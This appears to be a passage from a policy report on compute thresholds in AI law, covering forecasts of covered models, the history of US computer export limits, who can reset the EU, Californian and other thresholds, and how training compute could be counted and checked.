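Forecasts of how many models a fixed number will cover differ widely. Kumar and Manning estimated in April 2025 that by the end of 2028 there would be 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. These are 90% intervals, with medians of 165 and 81. The method has four steps:

1. Project the total compute that AI will use worldwide. One source gave growth of 3.4 times a year and another 6.3. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, which makes about 4.1.
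2. Allocate 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, experiments and other uses.
3. Assume that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute, and divide the total among models of different sizes in the same pattern as from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
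4. Draw models at random from each size range until they have used up its compute, then count those above each threshold.

The share of compute that goes to the largest model strongly affects the result. If that model takes half the compute, there can be at most two models of its size, compared with 20 if it takes a twentieth. The forecast relies on a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so Kumar and Manning think their medians are probably too low, but some of the models they count will never be on sale in Europe or America. They calculated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year.

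Two other forecasts from 2025 show how uncertain these counts are. Erben and colleagues fitted two curves to past data and projected between 25 and 2,007 models above 10²⁵, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. The different dates explain part of that spread, but the top figure is more than six times Kumar and Manning's upper limit for the end of 2028. A regulator would struggle to plan its staffing from such a wide range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considered only notable models with their own training run, and projected about 30 above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

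Epoch AI's list of actual models is the best check on these forecasts, though it stops in mid-2025. Epoch found 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it thought were probably below that level but might be above it.

| Count or forecast | Date | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, count | mid-2025 | 33, and possibly 22 more | 2 |
| Erben and colleagues, forecast | August 2025 to August 2026 | 25–2,007 | – |
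| Epoch AI, forecast | start of 2027 | – | 30 (scenarios: 10–80) |
| Kumar and Manning, forecast | end of 2028 | 103–306 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI, forecast | 2030 | – | 235 (scenarios: 61–528) |

The two forecasts for 10²⁶ are compatible. If Epoch's figure grew at a steady rate from 30 to 235, it would be about 118 at the end of 2028, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

The count of 33 models at the 10²⁵ threshold is near the bottom of Erben and colleagues' range, which makes their highest figures look implausible. Developers added about 15 models a year between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and mid-2025. To reach Kumar and Manning's lower limit of 103 by the end of 2028, they would have to add about 20 a year from then on, compared with 38 for the median and 78 for the upper limit. Even the lower limit therefore requires a modest acceleration.

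The count is rough because Epoch calls only 9 of the 33 estimates high-precision and gives no figure for 8 models. Six more have estimates below 1.43 × 10²⁵, close enough to the threshold that a 30% error could move them across it.

Above 10²⁶, the evidence is even thinner. The list includes Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch's later overview adds Grok 4. Epoch had projected about 10 such models by 2026. The others may exist without enough published information to identify them, or developers may have followed OpenAI in putting more effort into smaller models.

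Lower thresholds cover far more models. When Epoch made its forecast, at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ operations, the European Commission's indicator for a general-purpose model. Fewer than half of them counted as notable.

### Whether compute is still a useful filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against these laws in a 2024 paper, *On the limitations of compute thresholds as a governance strategy*. According to Erben and colleagues, she argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, and that counting training operations ignores data quality and better methods. They report that she also saw no clear scientific basis for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶, and expected any fixed number to be out of date soon.

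Later evidence supports much of this. GPT-5 took less training compute than the model it replaced. In its February 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. *Beyond Training* concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

However, a threshold can work even if compute doesn't determine capability, as long as the two are correlated closely enough to decide which models to examine. When a developer kept its training compute secret, Epoch AI often estimated it from the model's test scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is a fairly close relationship for a quantity that varies by many powers of ten.

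But Epoch had to restrict the comparison to get this result. It used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older ones would have distorted the estimates, and it left out reasoning models. Even then, one Chinese model, Qwen-2.5 72B, scored as if its training had taken 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold, when it had taken 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

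Compute is therefore a reasonable way to rank models of the same type and period, but a poor way to compare a 2026 model with one from 2023. Keeping the same threshold for years means comparing models from different periods.

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this but argue that compute is only a first filter. Erben and colleagues point out that the European Commission can designate a capable model below 10²⁵, so the threshold does not have to catch every capable model. *Beyond Training* also describes thresholds as useful for initial screening but not sufficient alone.

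This answer is stronger under some laws than others. The EU's procedures can correct the number in both directions, but South Korea's extra conditions can only exclude models. California and New York have no second stage, so compute alone decides whether a general-purpose model is covered. If Epoch's rough estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 took even less compute and was not a frontier model under California's definition, although it was OpenAI's flagship.

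## Who may reset a compute threshold, and by what rule

American export controls on computers are the closest precedent for resetting a compute threshold. In the 1990s exporters needed a licence to send computers above a set speed to certain countries. The government raised the limit repeatedly as computers improved, and in 2006 it also changed the unit of measurement. The limit applied to a machine's speed rather than to a total number of operations, but officials faced the same questions about who should change it, how often and for what reasons.

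### Computer export limits from 1991 to 2002

From August 1991 the US Commerce Department rated computers by "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress. The department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. In January 1996 it divided the world into four tiers with different limits. Tier 3 contained about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, where the US government feared that computers might help to develop weapons.

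The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. From August 2000 it applied to military buyers too.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, by an average factor of about 1.7 a year. It stayed at 7,000 MTOPS for the first three and a half years, and then there were five separate increases in the next two and a half. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 limit many of them would have needed a licence for export to China.

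The last increase reportedly followed Intel's introduction of its Itanium chip. A popular type of server with 32 of these chips would reach 190,000 MTOPS, and the new limit was just high enough to let American companies sell such servers to tier 3 countries without a licence.

The president could raise the limit without a vote in Congress, but a law passed in 1997 required the president to report on whether other countries already sold computers up to the new limit, all the military uses of such computers, and how those uses would affect national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the two reports of 2000 inadequate. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the reports considered what individual computers other countries could buy but ignored groups of linked computers. They described only some of the military uses and did not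 explain how any specific use would affect national security.

GAO made similar criticisms of later changes. *Export Controls* (2001) found the increase to 85,000 MTOPS inadequately justified, and *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis of the increase to 190,000. The president had to give reasons for each increase, but GAO could only criticise them, and the government went ahead both times.

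The government raised the limits mostly because faster computers had become widely available. McLoughlin and Fergusson report GAO's finding that it did so without first assessing the danger. The law defined neither "widely available" nor "controllable". But wide availability does not make a computer less useful to a weapons designer. In an often-repeated example, American engineers designed the F-22 fighter aircraft with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer. The 1996 rules let even military buyers in tier 3 have machines twice as fast without a licence.

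It was still reasonable to consider availability, since a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. By 2000 buyers could also build one from parts that needed no licence. Engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. In an analysis quoted by GAO, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security". Staff at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that clusters were harder to operate than to build, so the limit may still have hindered buyers somewhat.

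President Clinton concluded in January 2001 that no meaningful measure was left and that the controls on computer hardware should end. The 1997 law required those controls, so the president could raise the limit but not abolish it. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant part of the law. Supporters of MTOPS argued that an imperfect measure was better than none.

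### A new unit in 2006

By the early 2000s, experts agreed that MTOPS no longer ranked computers correctly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that the MTOPS formula overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary chips relative to specialised supercomputers. The formula had also become so complicated that experts could disagree about a computer's rating even when they had the manufacturer's confidential data.

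The United States and Japan proposed a replacement to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls, which accepted it in December 2005. American exporters had to use it from 24 April 2006. For each processor, the new formula is

adjusted peak performance = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

and the computer's rating is the sum over its processors. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers, and 0.3 for all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the official notice, calls the 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two types compared on real tasks. The unit is the weighted teraflop. The new limit for tier 3 was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector computer reached at 0.83 trillion operations per second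 and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

The formula did not solve the problem of clusters. It added processors together only if special hardware connected them, so the same number of processors could get very different ratings. The guide gives a speed of 0.0052 trillion operations per second for a common AMD processor:

| 1,024 processors | Calculation | Rating | Licence needed for tier 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
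| in a Cray supercomputer with its own network | 1,024 × 0.0052 × 0.3 | 1.60 | yes |
| in groups of four, joined by ordinary Ethernet | 4 × 0.0052 × 0.3 | 0.006 | no |

The bureau did this deliberately. Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, so it concentrated on specialised machines whose sale it could still control. The rating therefore reflected which machines the government could usefully license, and was a poor guide to how much computing a buyer could do.

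The 2006 notice made two kinds of change. For some minor limits, officials found a chip whose old rating matched the old limit, calculated its rating under the new formula and rounded up. For example, a limit of 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip, became 0.00001 weighted teraflops. This was close to a redefinition, because officials were trying to keep the limit the same size, as the 1959 agreement did for the pound. It was much less exact, though, because two chips with the same old rating could have different new ones.

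Officials reset the main limit, choosing 0.75 after considering how American laboratories used such machines, what the government could control and what tier 3 countries could already build. They changed the formula at the same time. The old and new formulas treated machines differently, so no single factor could convert between them, and Congress could not easily see how far the limit had moved from 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the president's report again failed to deal fully with the three required matters, and so did not give Congress the full implications of the change.

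Regulators could avoid this confusion for AI by publishing the two steps separately. Suppose the European Commission decided to count repeated calculations, which can add a third to a model's total, and also wanted a higher threshold. It could first state that 10²⁵ operations under the old rule correspond to at most 1.33 × 10²⁵ under the new one, and then give its reasons for any further increase.

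The limit still needed resetting after the unit changed. *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* records that the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the new limit, less than four years after the American rule took effect. The president's report on the change reached Congress in February 2011.

### Who can change today's thresholds

| Threshold | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
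| EU AI Act, 10²⁵ | European Commission | delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| Commission's indicator, 10²³ | European Commission | new guidelines |
| California SB 53, 10²⁶ | state legislature | new Act, after yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act, 10²⁶ | state legislature | new Act |
| South Korea, 10²⁶ | national government | new presidential decree |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this by a delegated act, a binding rule that it adopts under a power in the main law. Either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can stop the act, but neither has to vote for it.

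The procedure is in Article 97, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) partly rewrote:

1. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
2. Each has three months to object, and either can extend this to six.
3. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so earlier if both say that they will not object.

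The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke it at any time, though acts already in force would remain valid. The Commission must report on its use of the power around November 2028, about nine months before the five years end.

This is a stronger check than the American one of the 1990s, because a body that finds the Commission's reasons inadequate can block the change. It is also fairly quick. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by a factor of about 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six. Someone who wants a tenfold increase in the threshold can wait that long. The time the Commission takes to decide whether to act at all is likely to matter more than this delay.

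Article 53(5) of the Act also lets the Commission adopt delegated acts that set out how providers must measure and calculate the figures in their technical documentation, including training compute. The Commission's guidelines on counting do not bind providers, but a method set by delegated act would. The Commission could use one to settle, for example, whether discarded synthetic data counts, without changing the 10²⁵ threshold. That would still alter which models exceed the threshold, so Parliament and the Council would have good reason to examine it as carefully as a reset.

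California's arrangement is slower, because the legislature can ignore the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how simple the test is, whether developers can tell before training begins if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards.

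New York's number is also in a statute, so a regulation normally cannot change it. If California moved to 10²⁷ and New York did not, the same model could count as a frontier model in one state but not in the other. South Korea's number is the easiest to change, because it is in a decree that the government can amend without a vote in the National Assembly.

### The European debate over 10²⁵

In an April article for the news service MLex, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold. Tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. The Commission had not committed to a change.

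Three months later, Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act for the first time. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, banned AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images and changed dozens of other provisions. It did not amend Article 51, so the threshold remained at 10²⁵, and the Commission kept its power to change it.

Erben and colleagues make the most detailed proposal for a new threshold. They recommend 10²⁶, which is meant to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their study for the Joint Research Centre does not represent the Commission's position.

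The effect of that change would depend a lot on its date. In mid-2025 Epoch AI knew of only two models above 10²⁶, far fewer than the study intended to cover. Epoch forecast about 30 by the start of 2027, which would be too many. A fixed threshold can suit a staff of a given size, but perhaps only for a year or so.

Raising the threshold would also remove some important models from the presumption. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, would no longer be covered, which may be reasonable for a model released in 2024. GPT-5 would probably be excluded too, as it probably is under California's definition. For such models, the burden of proof would shift from the provider to the Commission.

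Raising the threshold also poses a legal difficulty, because the study's main reason for a higher number is that officials can examine only so many models, while Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art and not to the Commission's workload. The Commission would probably have to argue that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations no longer matches the most advanced ones. That is easy to defend for most such models, but better algorithms, which the article mentions as a reason for changing the threshold, weaken the argument because they let developers build more capable models with the same compute.

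Delaying a reset creates work even if nobody enforces the threshold strictly. Providers of ordinary models must notify the Commission and either meet the extra duties or contest the classification, and officials must read what they send. But a company planning its next model can rely on a number that has not changed since 2023. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the law could both adapt to the market and remain predictable.

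### A fixed number with regular reviews

Erben and colleagues suggest that the authority enforcing the Act should review the threshold twice a year, with advice from technical experts. It could also call an extra review if something important changed. Each review would consider the number of models above the threshold, recent gains in capability and new evidence on algorithmic efficiency.

A growing number of covered models is a reason to raise the threshold, and better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but the study doesn't assign weights to the two. It acknowledges that someone must first decide what the threshold is for. Until then, two reviewers could agree on all the facts and still recommend opposite changes.

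The evidence on efficiency is also poor, because most researchers can't afford the experiments that would measure it. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities fund some of these experiments. Each would compare training runs that differ in a single method, to measure how much compute that method saves. Funding them would be more useful than adding a third or fourth review each year based on the same uncertain estimates.

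A review need not change the threshold. If every review did, the threshold would change once or twice during a nine-month training run. The authority could avoid this by deciding in advance how much the evidence must change before it resets the threshold. For example, the authority might keep the current threshold as long as it covers between 10 and 30 current models. The American limit of the 1990s had no such rule, and it stayed the same for three and a half years, then rose five times in rapid succession.

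### A number tied to the largest training run

Erben and colleagues also describe a threshold that would adjust automatically. It might be set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, so if that run took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵.

Kumar and Manning's forecast of a steady 14 to 16 models a year under such a rule is a median for 2025 to 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. The reason for this stability lies in how developers divide their compute between large and small models. In the data from 2017 to 2023, models up to half the size of the year's largest used roughly half of all training compute, models up to a tenth of its size used roughly a tenth, and so on. (Size here means training compute.) If that pattern held exactly, the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest would be

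ln 10 ÷ *s* ≈ 2.3 ÷ *s*

where *s* is the largest run's share of the year's training compute. A share of 15% gives 15 models, 38% gives 6 and 6.6% gives 35. The total amount of compute cancels out, so the count stays the same even if every run becomes five times larger. It changes only if training becomes more or less concentrated in a few very large runs.

A steady count would help an office with a fixed number of staff. But the rule requires somebody to know the size of the largest run, and developers often keep that secret. In July 2026 the threshold would have been 5 × 10²⁵ if based on Grok 4, the largest known run, and about 4 × 10²⁶ if based on fivefold yearly growth since Grok-3.

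Erben and colleagues suggest using the growth trend because it depends less on any one model. This protects the threshold from a mistaken estimate for a single run, but not from a change in the trend. If runs are no longer growing as fast, a threshold of 4 × 10²⁶ would probably cover only Grok-3 and Grok 4 among the models with public estimates.

Tying the threshold to one run also lets a single company influence its competitors' duties. A developer that announced a run of 10²⁷ operations would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and release every rival below that figure from the law. The developer itself would still be covered, because its own run would be ten times the threshold. A false or exaggerated announcement would have the same effect until somebody corrected it.

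The greatest weakness of a relative threshold is that it follows the market without any prior assessment of the danger, as GAO found with the limit in the export controls. It therefore suits the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities better than it would suit a law about a fixed danger. It is also unclear whether the Commission could introduce a relative threshold by delegated act, since a power to amend a threshold may not extend to replacing the number with a formula.

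### Continuous assessment by experts

Officials could instead decide model by model, with compute as one piece of evidence among several. Article 51(1)(b) of the AI Act already allows this. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, test results and the number of users in the EU, among other factors.

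Assessment can cover cases that any numerical threshold would miss, such as a small model with unusual abilities or one that reasons for a long time before answering. It can also take account of new evidence within weeks, without waiting for a delegated act. But most of the evidence is available only after training, and assessing a model takes far more work than checking whether its compute exceeds a threshold. Deciding whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models may take months and end in court.

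Experts may also change their minds for good reasons. Erben and colleagues say their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier, before reasoning models appeared. A developer planning an 18-month project would find it hard to rely on such judgements unless the experts published their criteria and kept to them for a stated period.

### A training run that began before the change

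A model already in training when the threshold changes is a good test of these rules. Suppose a developer starts a training run on 1 March and finishes it on 1 September, using 6 × 10²⁵ operations at a steady rate. The developer plans to release the model on 1 October. The threshold changes on 1 June, when the run is half finished.

Under a fixed threshold of 10²⁵, the developer notifies the Commission before training starts. The run passes 10²⁵ around the end of March, when the duties for models with systemic risk begin to apply. If a delegated act raises the threshold to 10²⁶ on 1 June, the model is no longer presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The developer has spent money on safeguards that a competitor starting in June would not need, but it had warning, because the Commission must notify a delegated act before it takes effect.

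Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known run. On 1 March it is 5 × 10²⁵, so the planned model is covered. On 1 June a rival announces a run of 10²⁷, which raises the threshold to 10²⁶ and ends the developer's duties that day. Only the rival could have warned the developer beforehand.

Under continuous assessment, the developer does not know on 1 March whether the duties will apply, and the experts may not know until they can test the model in September.

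| Rule | On 1 March | After 1 June | Warning of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵, raised to 10²⁶ by delegated act | covered | not covered | usually three to six months |
| a tenth of the largest known run | covered | not covered | none |
| expert assessment | uncertain | uncertain until testing | depends on the published criteria |

Lowering a threshold causes more trouble than raising it. Suppose another developer is training a model that will take 8 × 10²⁴ operations on the same schedule, and the fixed threshold falls from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ on 1 June. By then the run has used 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and it will pass the new threshold about three weeks later. The developer started with no duties under the presumption and must now, partway through the run, assess risks and protect the model from theft.

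The relative rule would rarely lower the threshold, because the largest run to date can only get larger, but a corrected estimate could. If Epoch AI found that the largest run had used 4 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would fall from 5 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵. A model with 4.5 × 10²⁵ would then be covered, although nobody had trained anything or changed the law. The pound could also change without a change in the law when one cylinder defined it, though nobody's legal duties depended on a change as large as a fifth of its weight.

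### Which date should decide

The AI Act already gives models that predate its rules extra time to comply, until August 2027. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that this extra time depends on when the provider put the model on the market, not when training began. If a delegated act that lowered the threshold used the same test, the second developer would get no extra time, because it planned to release its model in October, after the change.

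A law could instead apply the threshold in force when training began. That would let developers plan with certainty but also give them a reason to start early. A delegated act is public for months before it takes effect, so a company could begin a small run in that time and expand it later. The start of training is also hard to identify. A developer may build on a model it trained two years earlier, pause a run, or train almost continuously and release a new version every few weeks.

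A fixed grace period avoids most of these problems. If a lower threshold applied only to models released at least six months after the change, the second developer could release its model on 1 October without new duties, since the period would end on 1 December. An official would need to know only the release date, which is public. However, the presumption would never apply to some capable models unless the law also required their providers to comply later, as the AI Act did for older models. The Commission could still designate any that seemed dangerous.

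An increase needs no such delay. Once the Commission has decided that models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ do not need the extra duties, there is little point in keeping them for models that started earlier. The American rules of 2000 handled this badly. The licence limit for tier 3 rose to 28,000 MTOPS at once, but a separate rule required exporters to notify the government of any sale above 12,500 MTOPS, and that level did not change until February 2001. For six months, someone exporting a 20,000 MTOPS computer to China did not need a licence under the new limit but still had to give notice. If an agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

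How often a threshold should change also depends on what else the law allows. The EU can keep its number for a year or two and designate the few models that the number misses, which gives most developers a figure they can plan around. California has no power to designate a model below 10²⁶, so if its number becomes outdated, only a new Act can cover the models it misses. Its legislature therefore has more reason to act promptly on the yearly recommendations, even if this makes the threshold less predictable.

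## What could serve as a reference standard for compute

The history of the pound suggests an argument about compute thresholds:

1. A legal quantity is only as definite as its standard.
2. A standard needs independent checks.
3. Training compute has a number in law but no agreed standard for counting.
4. The law should therefore fix a dated counting procedure alongside the number.

"Dated" means the law names one version of the procedure, for example "more than 10²⁵ operations, counted under the rules of 1 January 2027". A later revision would have no legal effect until lawmakers changed the date. Training compute differs from the pound in several ways, some of which weaken the argument.

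### Whether a count needs a standard

A training run uses a whole number of operations, and that number cannot change afterwards as the mass of a metal weight can. Compute may therefore seem to need no reference standard.

A town's population is also a whole number, but it depends on the census rules for counting students, visitors and soldiers abroad. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's training compute is more than 500 times larger if the count includes the searches the program made while playing itself. The missing standard for compute is a document of counting rules, like the test procedure that defines Rockwell hardness. Somebody would have to revise it because developers keep inventing methods it does not mention, but unlike a physical standard, it would not have to be kept in a vault or compared with copies. Erben and colleagues expect that new techniques could undermine a set of counting rules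 in less than a year.

A more serious objection is that lawmakers count operations as a sign of what a model can do, whereas a pound of butter is simply that much butter. If the sign is unreliable, careful counting may be wasted effort. It may even do harm, because every definition gives developers a reason to satisfy its wording while avoiding its purpose. For example, the European Commission's guidelines leave out the compute used to generate public synthetic data, so a developer just above 10²⁵ operations could publish its synthetic data and subtract that compute.

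This objection is partly right. A counting standard cannot make compute a better sign of capability, so it would be a mistake to put much effort into extra precision. But clear rules are useful even for a rough proxy, since two developers that do the same thing should get the same legal result. Researchers also need comparable totals to find out how good the proxy is. If one model outperforms another with the same reported compute, its developer may have found a better algorithm or may have left more out of the count.

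### Checks for a rough estimate

Checks like Miller's may seem absurd for a quantity as rough as training compute. Its two usual estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, whereas the pound's values in kilograms disagreed by less than one part in a million.

However, a check on compute only has to detect errors large enough to change a legal result. If a provider reports 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the European threshold applies unless the true total is a fifth of that or less. If it reports 9 × 10²⁴, a true total just over 11% higher would cross the threshold. A regulator can therefore check most models roughly and examine the few near the threshold more carefully.

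Better records would also reduce the disagreement, since outsiders often have to guess some of the inputs. Erben and colleagues warn that even complete records give only an approximation, because a chip's design and software affect how many operations it performs. A standard could avoid this problem by defining training compute as the operations that the training calculation requires on paper, whatever the chips do. Two people with the same records would then get the same total, and measurements from the chips would serve as a check. British law made a similar change when it defined the pound by a number instead of the platinum cylinder. However, the AI Act refers to computation "used for" training, so this definition would be safest if a binding rule set it.

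Independent checks matter most where somebody gains from a wrong answer. A developer just above a threshold gains from a low count, just as a trader who sells by weight gains from using weights that are too light. A developer at fifty times the threshold would gain nothing by reporting forty times. Under Victorian law, inspectors tested shop weights against local standards rather than relying on traders' honesty.

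Compute is harder to inspect than weight, because a customer can weigh a bag of sugar again on another scale, but nobody can measure a training run again after it has finished. An inspector can count the finished model's parameters but can't tell from the model how many tokens its developer used, and so has to rely on records from the time. Providers of general-purpose models can sign the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code's documentation rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, signatories keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until 10 years after the model's release. They send the compute figures to the Commission's AI Office only if it asks.

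### One model with two totals

Someone could reply that the Commission's guidelines, with their eight worked examples, are already a standard in practice, though they do not bind providers.

The European Commission (2025) used the short formula for six of its example models and the hardware method for the other two, but never tried both methods on the same model. "Model H" is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 chip time to train. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission put the model's training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

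The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* gives the same number of hours on the same chip, so this is almost certainly Model H. The card also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. By the short formula, that makes

6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²²

This is about a tenth of the Commission's figure, which is enough to put it below 10²³, the threshold the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.

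There are several possible explanations:

- Utilisation may have been nearer 5% than 50%.
- Meta made the model by pruning, which means removing parameters from a larger model, and some of the hours may belong to the larger one.
- The token count covers only pre-training, while the hours may include later stages.
- The short formula leaves out attention, which tends to be a larger share of the work in a small model.

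Meta could probably resolve the disagreement from its records. The guidelines do not specify which method to prefer when the two disagree, and a 30% margin is too small to cover a tenfold gap. Compute therefore has no agreed standard, even though the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum agree on many of the rules.

### A new procedure can reverse the order of two models

When the number replaced the cylinder in 1964, shopkeepers did not need new weights. A new counting procedure would affect some models much more than others. Suppose a revision began to count calculations that the software repeats to save memory, and that only one of two developers had used this technique:

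| Model | Old count | New count |
|---|---|---|
| A, with repeated calculations | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| B, without them | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

Only B exceeds 10²⁵ under the old procedure, but both A and B do under the new one. Raising the threshold to 1.2 × 10²⁵ would exclude A again but also exclude B. No threshold can exclude A and still include B, because A now has the higher count.

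This differs from the pound, but it strengthens the case for naming a dated version of the procedure in the law. If a law refers to the latest version, the experts who revise the procedure also decide who has legal duties. If it names a dated version, a revision takes legal effect only when whoever has the power to change the threshold adopts it. Before doing so, they could publish a list of the known models that would move from one side of the threshold to the other.

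A procedure fixed at one date may become outdated. The 1824 Act's inaccurate rule for restoring the pound from water stayed in force for 31 years. A compute procedure would need a fixed timetable for revision and a general rule for techniques it does not mention. The Commission's rule, that compute counts if it contributes to the model's capabilities, could cover those techniques until the next version.

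### Test cases and several estimators

Of the candidate standards, only a written procedure can settle what to count. The others are ways to check whether the procedure is clear and whether a developer has followed it.

Worked test cases would make a procedure easier to apply. Each case would describe a training run and give its official compute total. The example below counts the training compute of a dense model with 60 billion parameters under the Commission's guidelines. A separate model of the same size generated the synthetic text.

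| Work | Operations | Counts? |
|---|---|---|
| pre-training on 20 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | yes |
| repeating every forward pass to save memory | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | no |
| writing 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic text and keeping 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | yes |
| safety tests on 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | no |

The official total for the test case would be 7.8 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold, while adding up all the work gives 1.03 × 10²⁵, which is above it. If a developer's software gave the higher figure, the developer would know before reporting on a real model that it had misread a rule. A test case could not show that a developer had entered a false number of tokens for its own model.

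A regulator could also give the records of one training run to five separate teams and ask each to calculate the compute used. If four teams got about 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations and the fifth got 1.18 × 10²⁵, the fifth had probably interpreted a rule differently, and the drafters could reword that rule. Tülu 405B would suit this exercise because AllenAI has already published much of the information needed. If all five teams agreed, the rules would probably be clear, but the records could still be false, or all the teams could have made the same mistake.

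### Two estimates from the same records

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report their compute by both the short formula and the hardware method. The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's code of practice already collects most of the inputs. For Llama 3.1 405B, a provider could enter these figures, rounded as far as the form allows:

- 4.1 × 10¹¹ parameters and 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens, which give 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations by the short formula
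- 1 × 10⁶ days on H100 chips, which give 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 41% utilisation

Without rounding, the hardware method gives 4.5 × 10²⁵. The form accepts a single significant figure for chip-days, so "1 × 10⁶" can mean anything from 950,000 to 1.5 million. It also has no separate field for utilisation, although a provider could include this in its description of the method. Adding a second significant figure and a utilisation field would create almost no extra work for providers and make the comparison much more useful.

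A regulator also has to decide how large a disagreement is suspicious. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That is too generous, because Model H's two totals would narrowly pass. A developer could also report 9 × 10²⁴ for a model whose total, calculated from its chip records, was 5 × 10²⁵. According to the same study, the two methods usually differ by no more than a factor of two, so it would be better to ask for an explanation when the gap exceeds that.

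Electricity use could provide a third estimate, but only if somebody has measured it. Meta's card for Llama 3.2 1B relies on chip-hours and each chip's peak power of 700 watts:

370,000 hours × 0.7 kW = 259,000 kWh

Dividing this figure by 0.7 kW just returns the 370,000 hours, so it cannot be used to detect an error in the hours. The code's form allows providers to estimate energy consumption from their computing resources when they do not know the actual amount.

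Comparing methods works best for catching careless mistakes, such as a wrong token count. A dishonest developer could leave out both the tokens and the chip-hours for a whole stage of training, such as reinforcement learning. Both estimates would then be too low but could still agree.

### Records from cloud companies and chips

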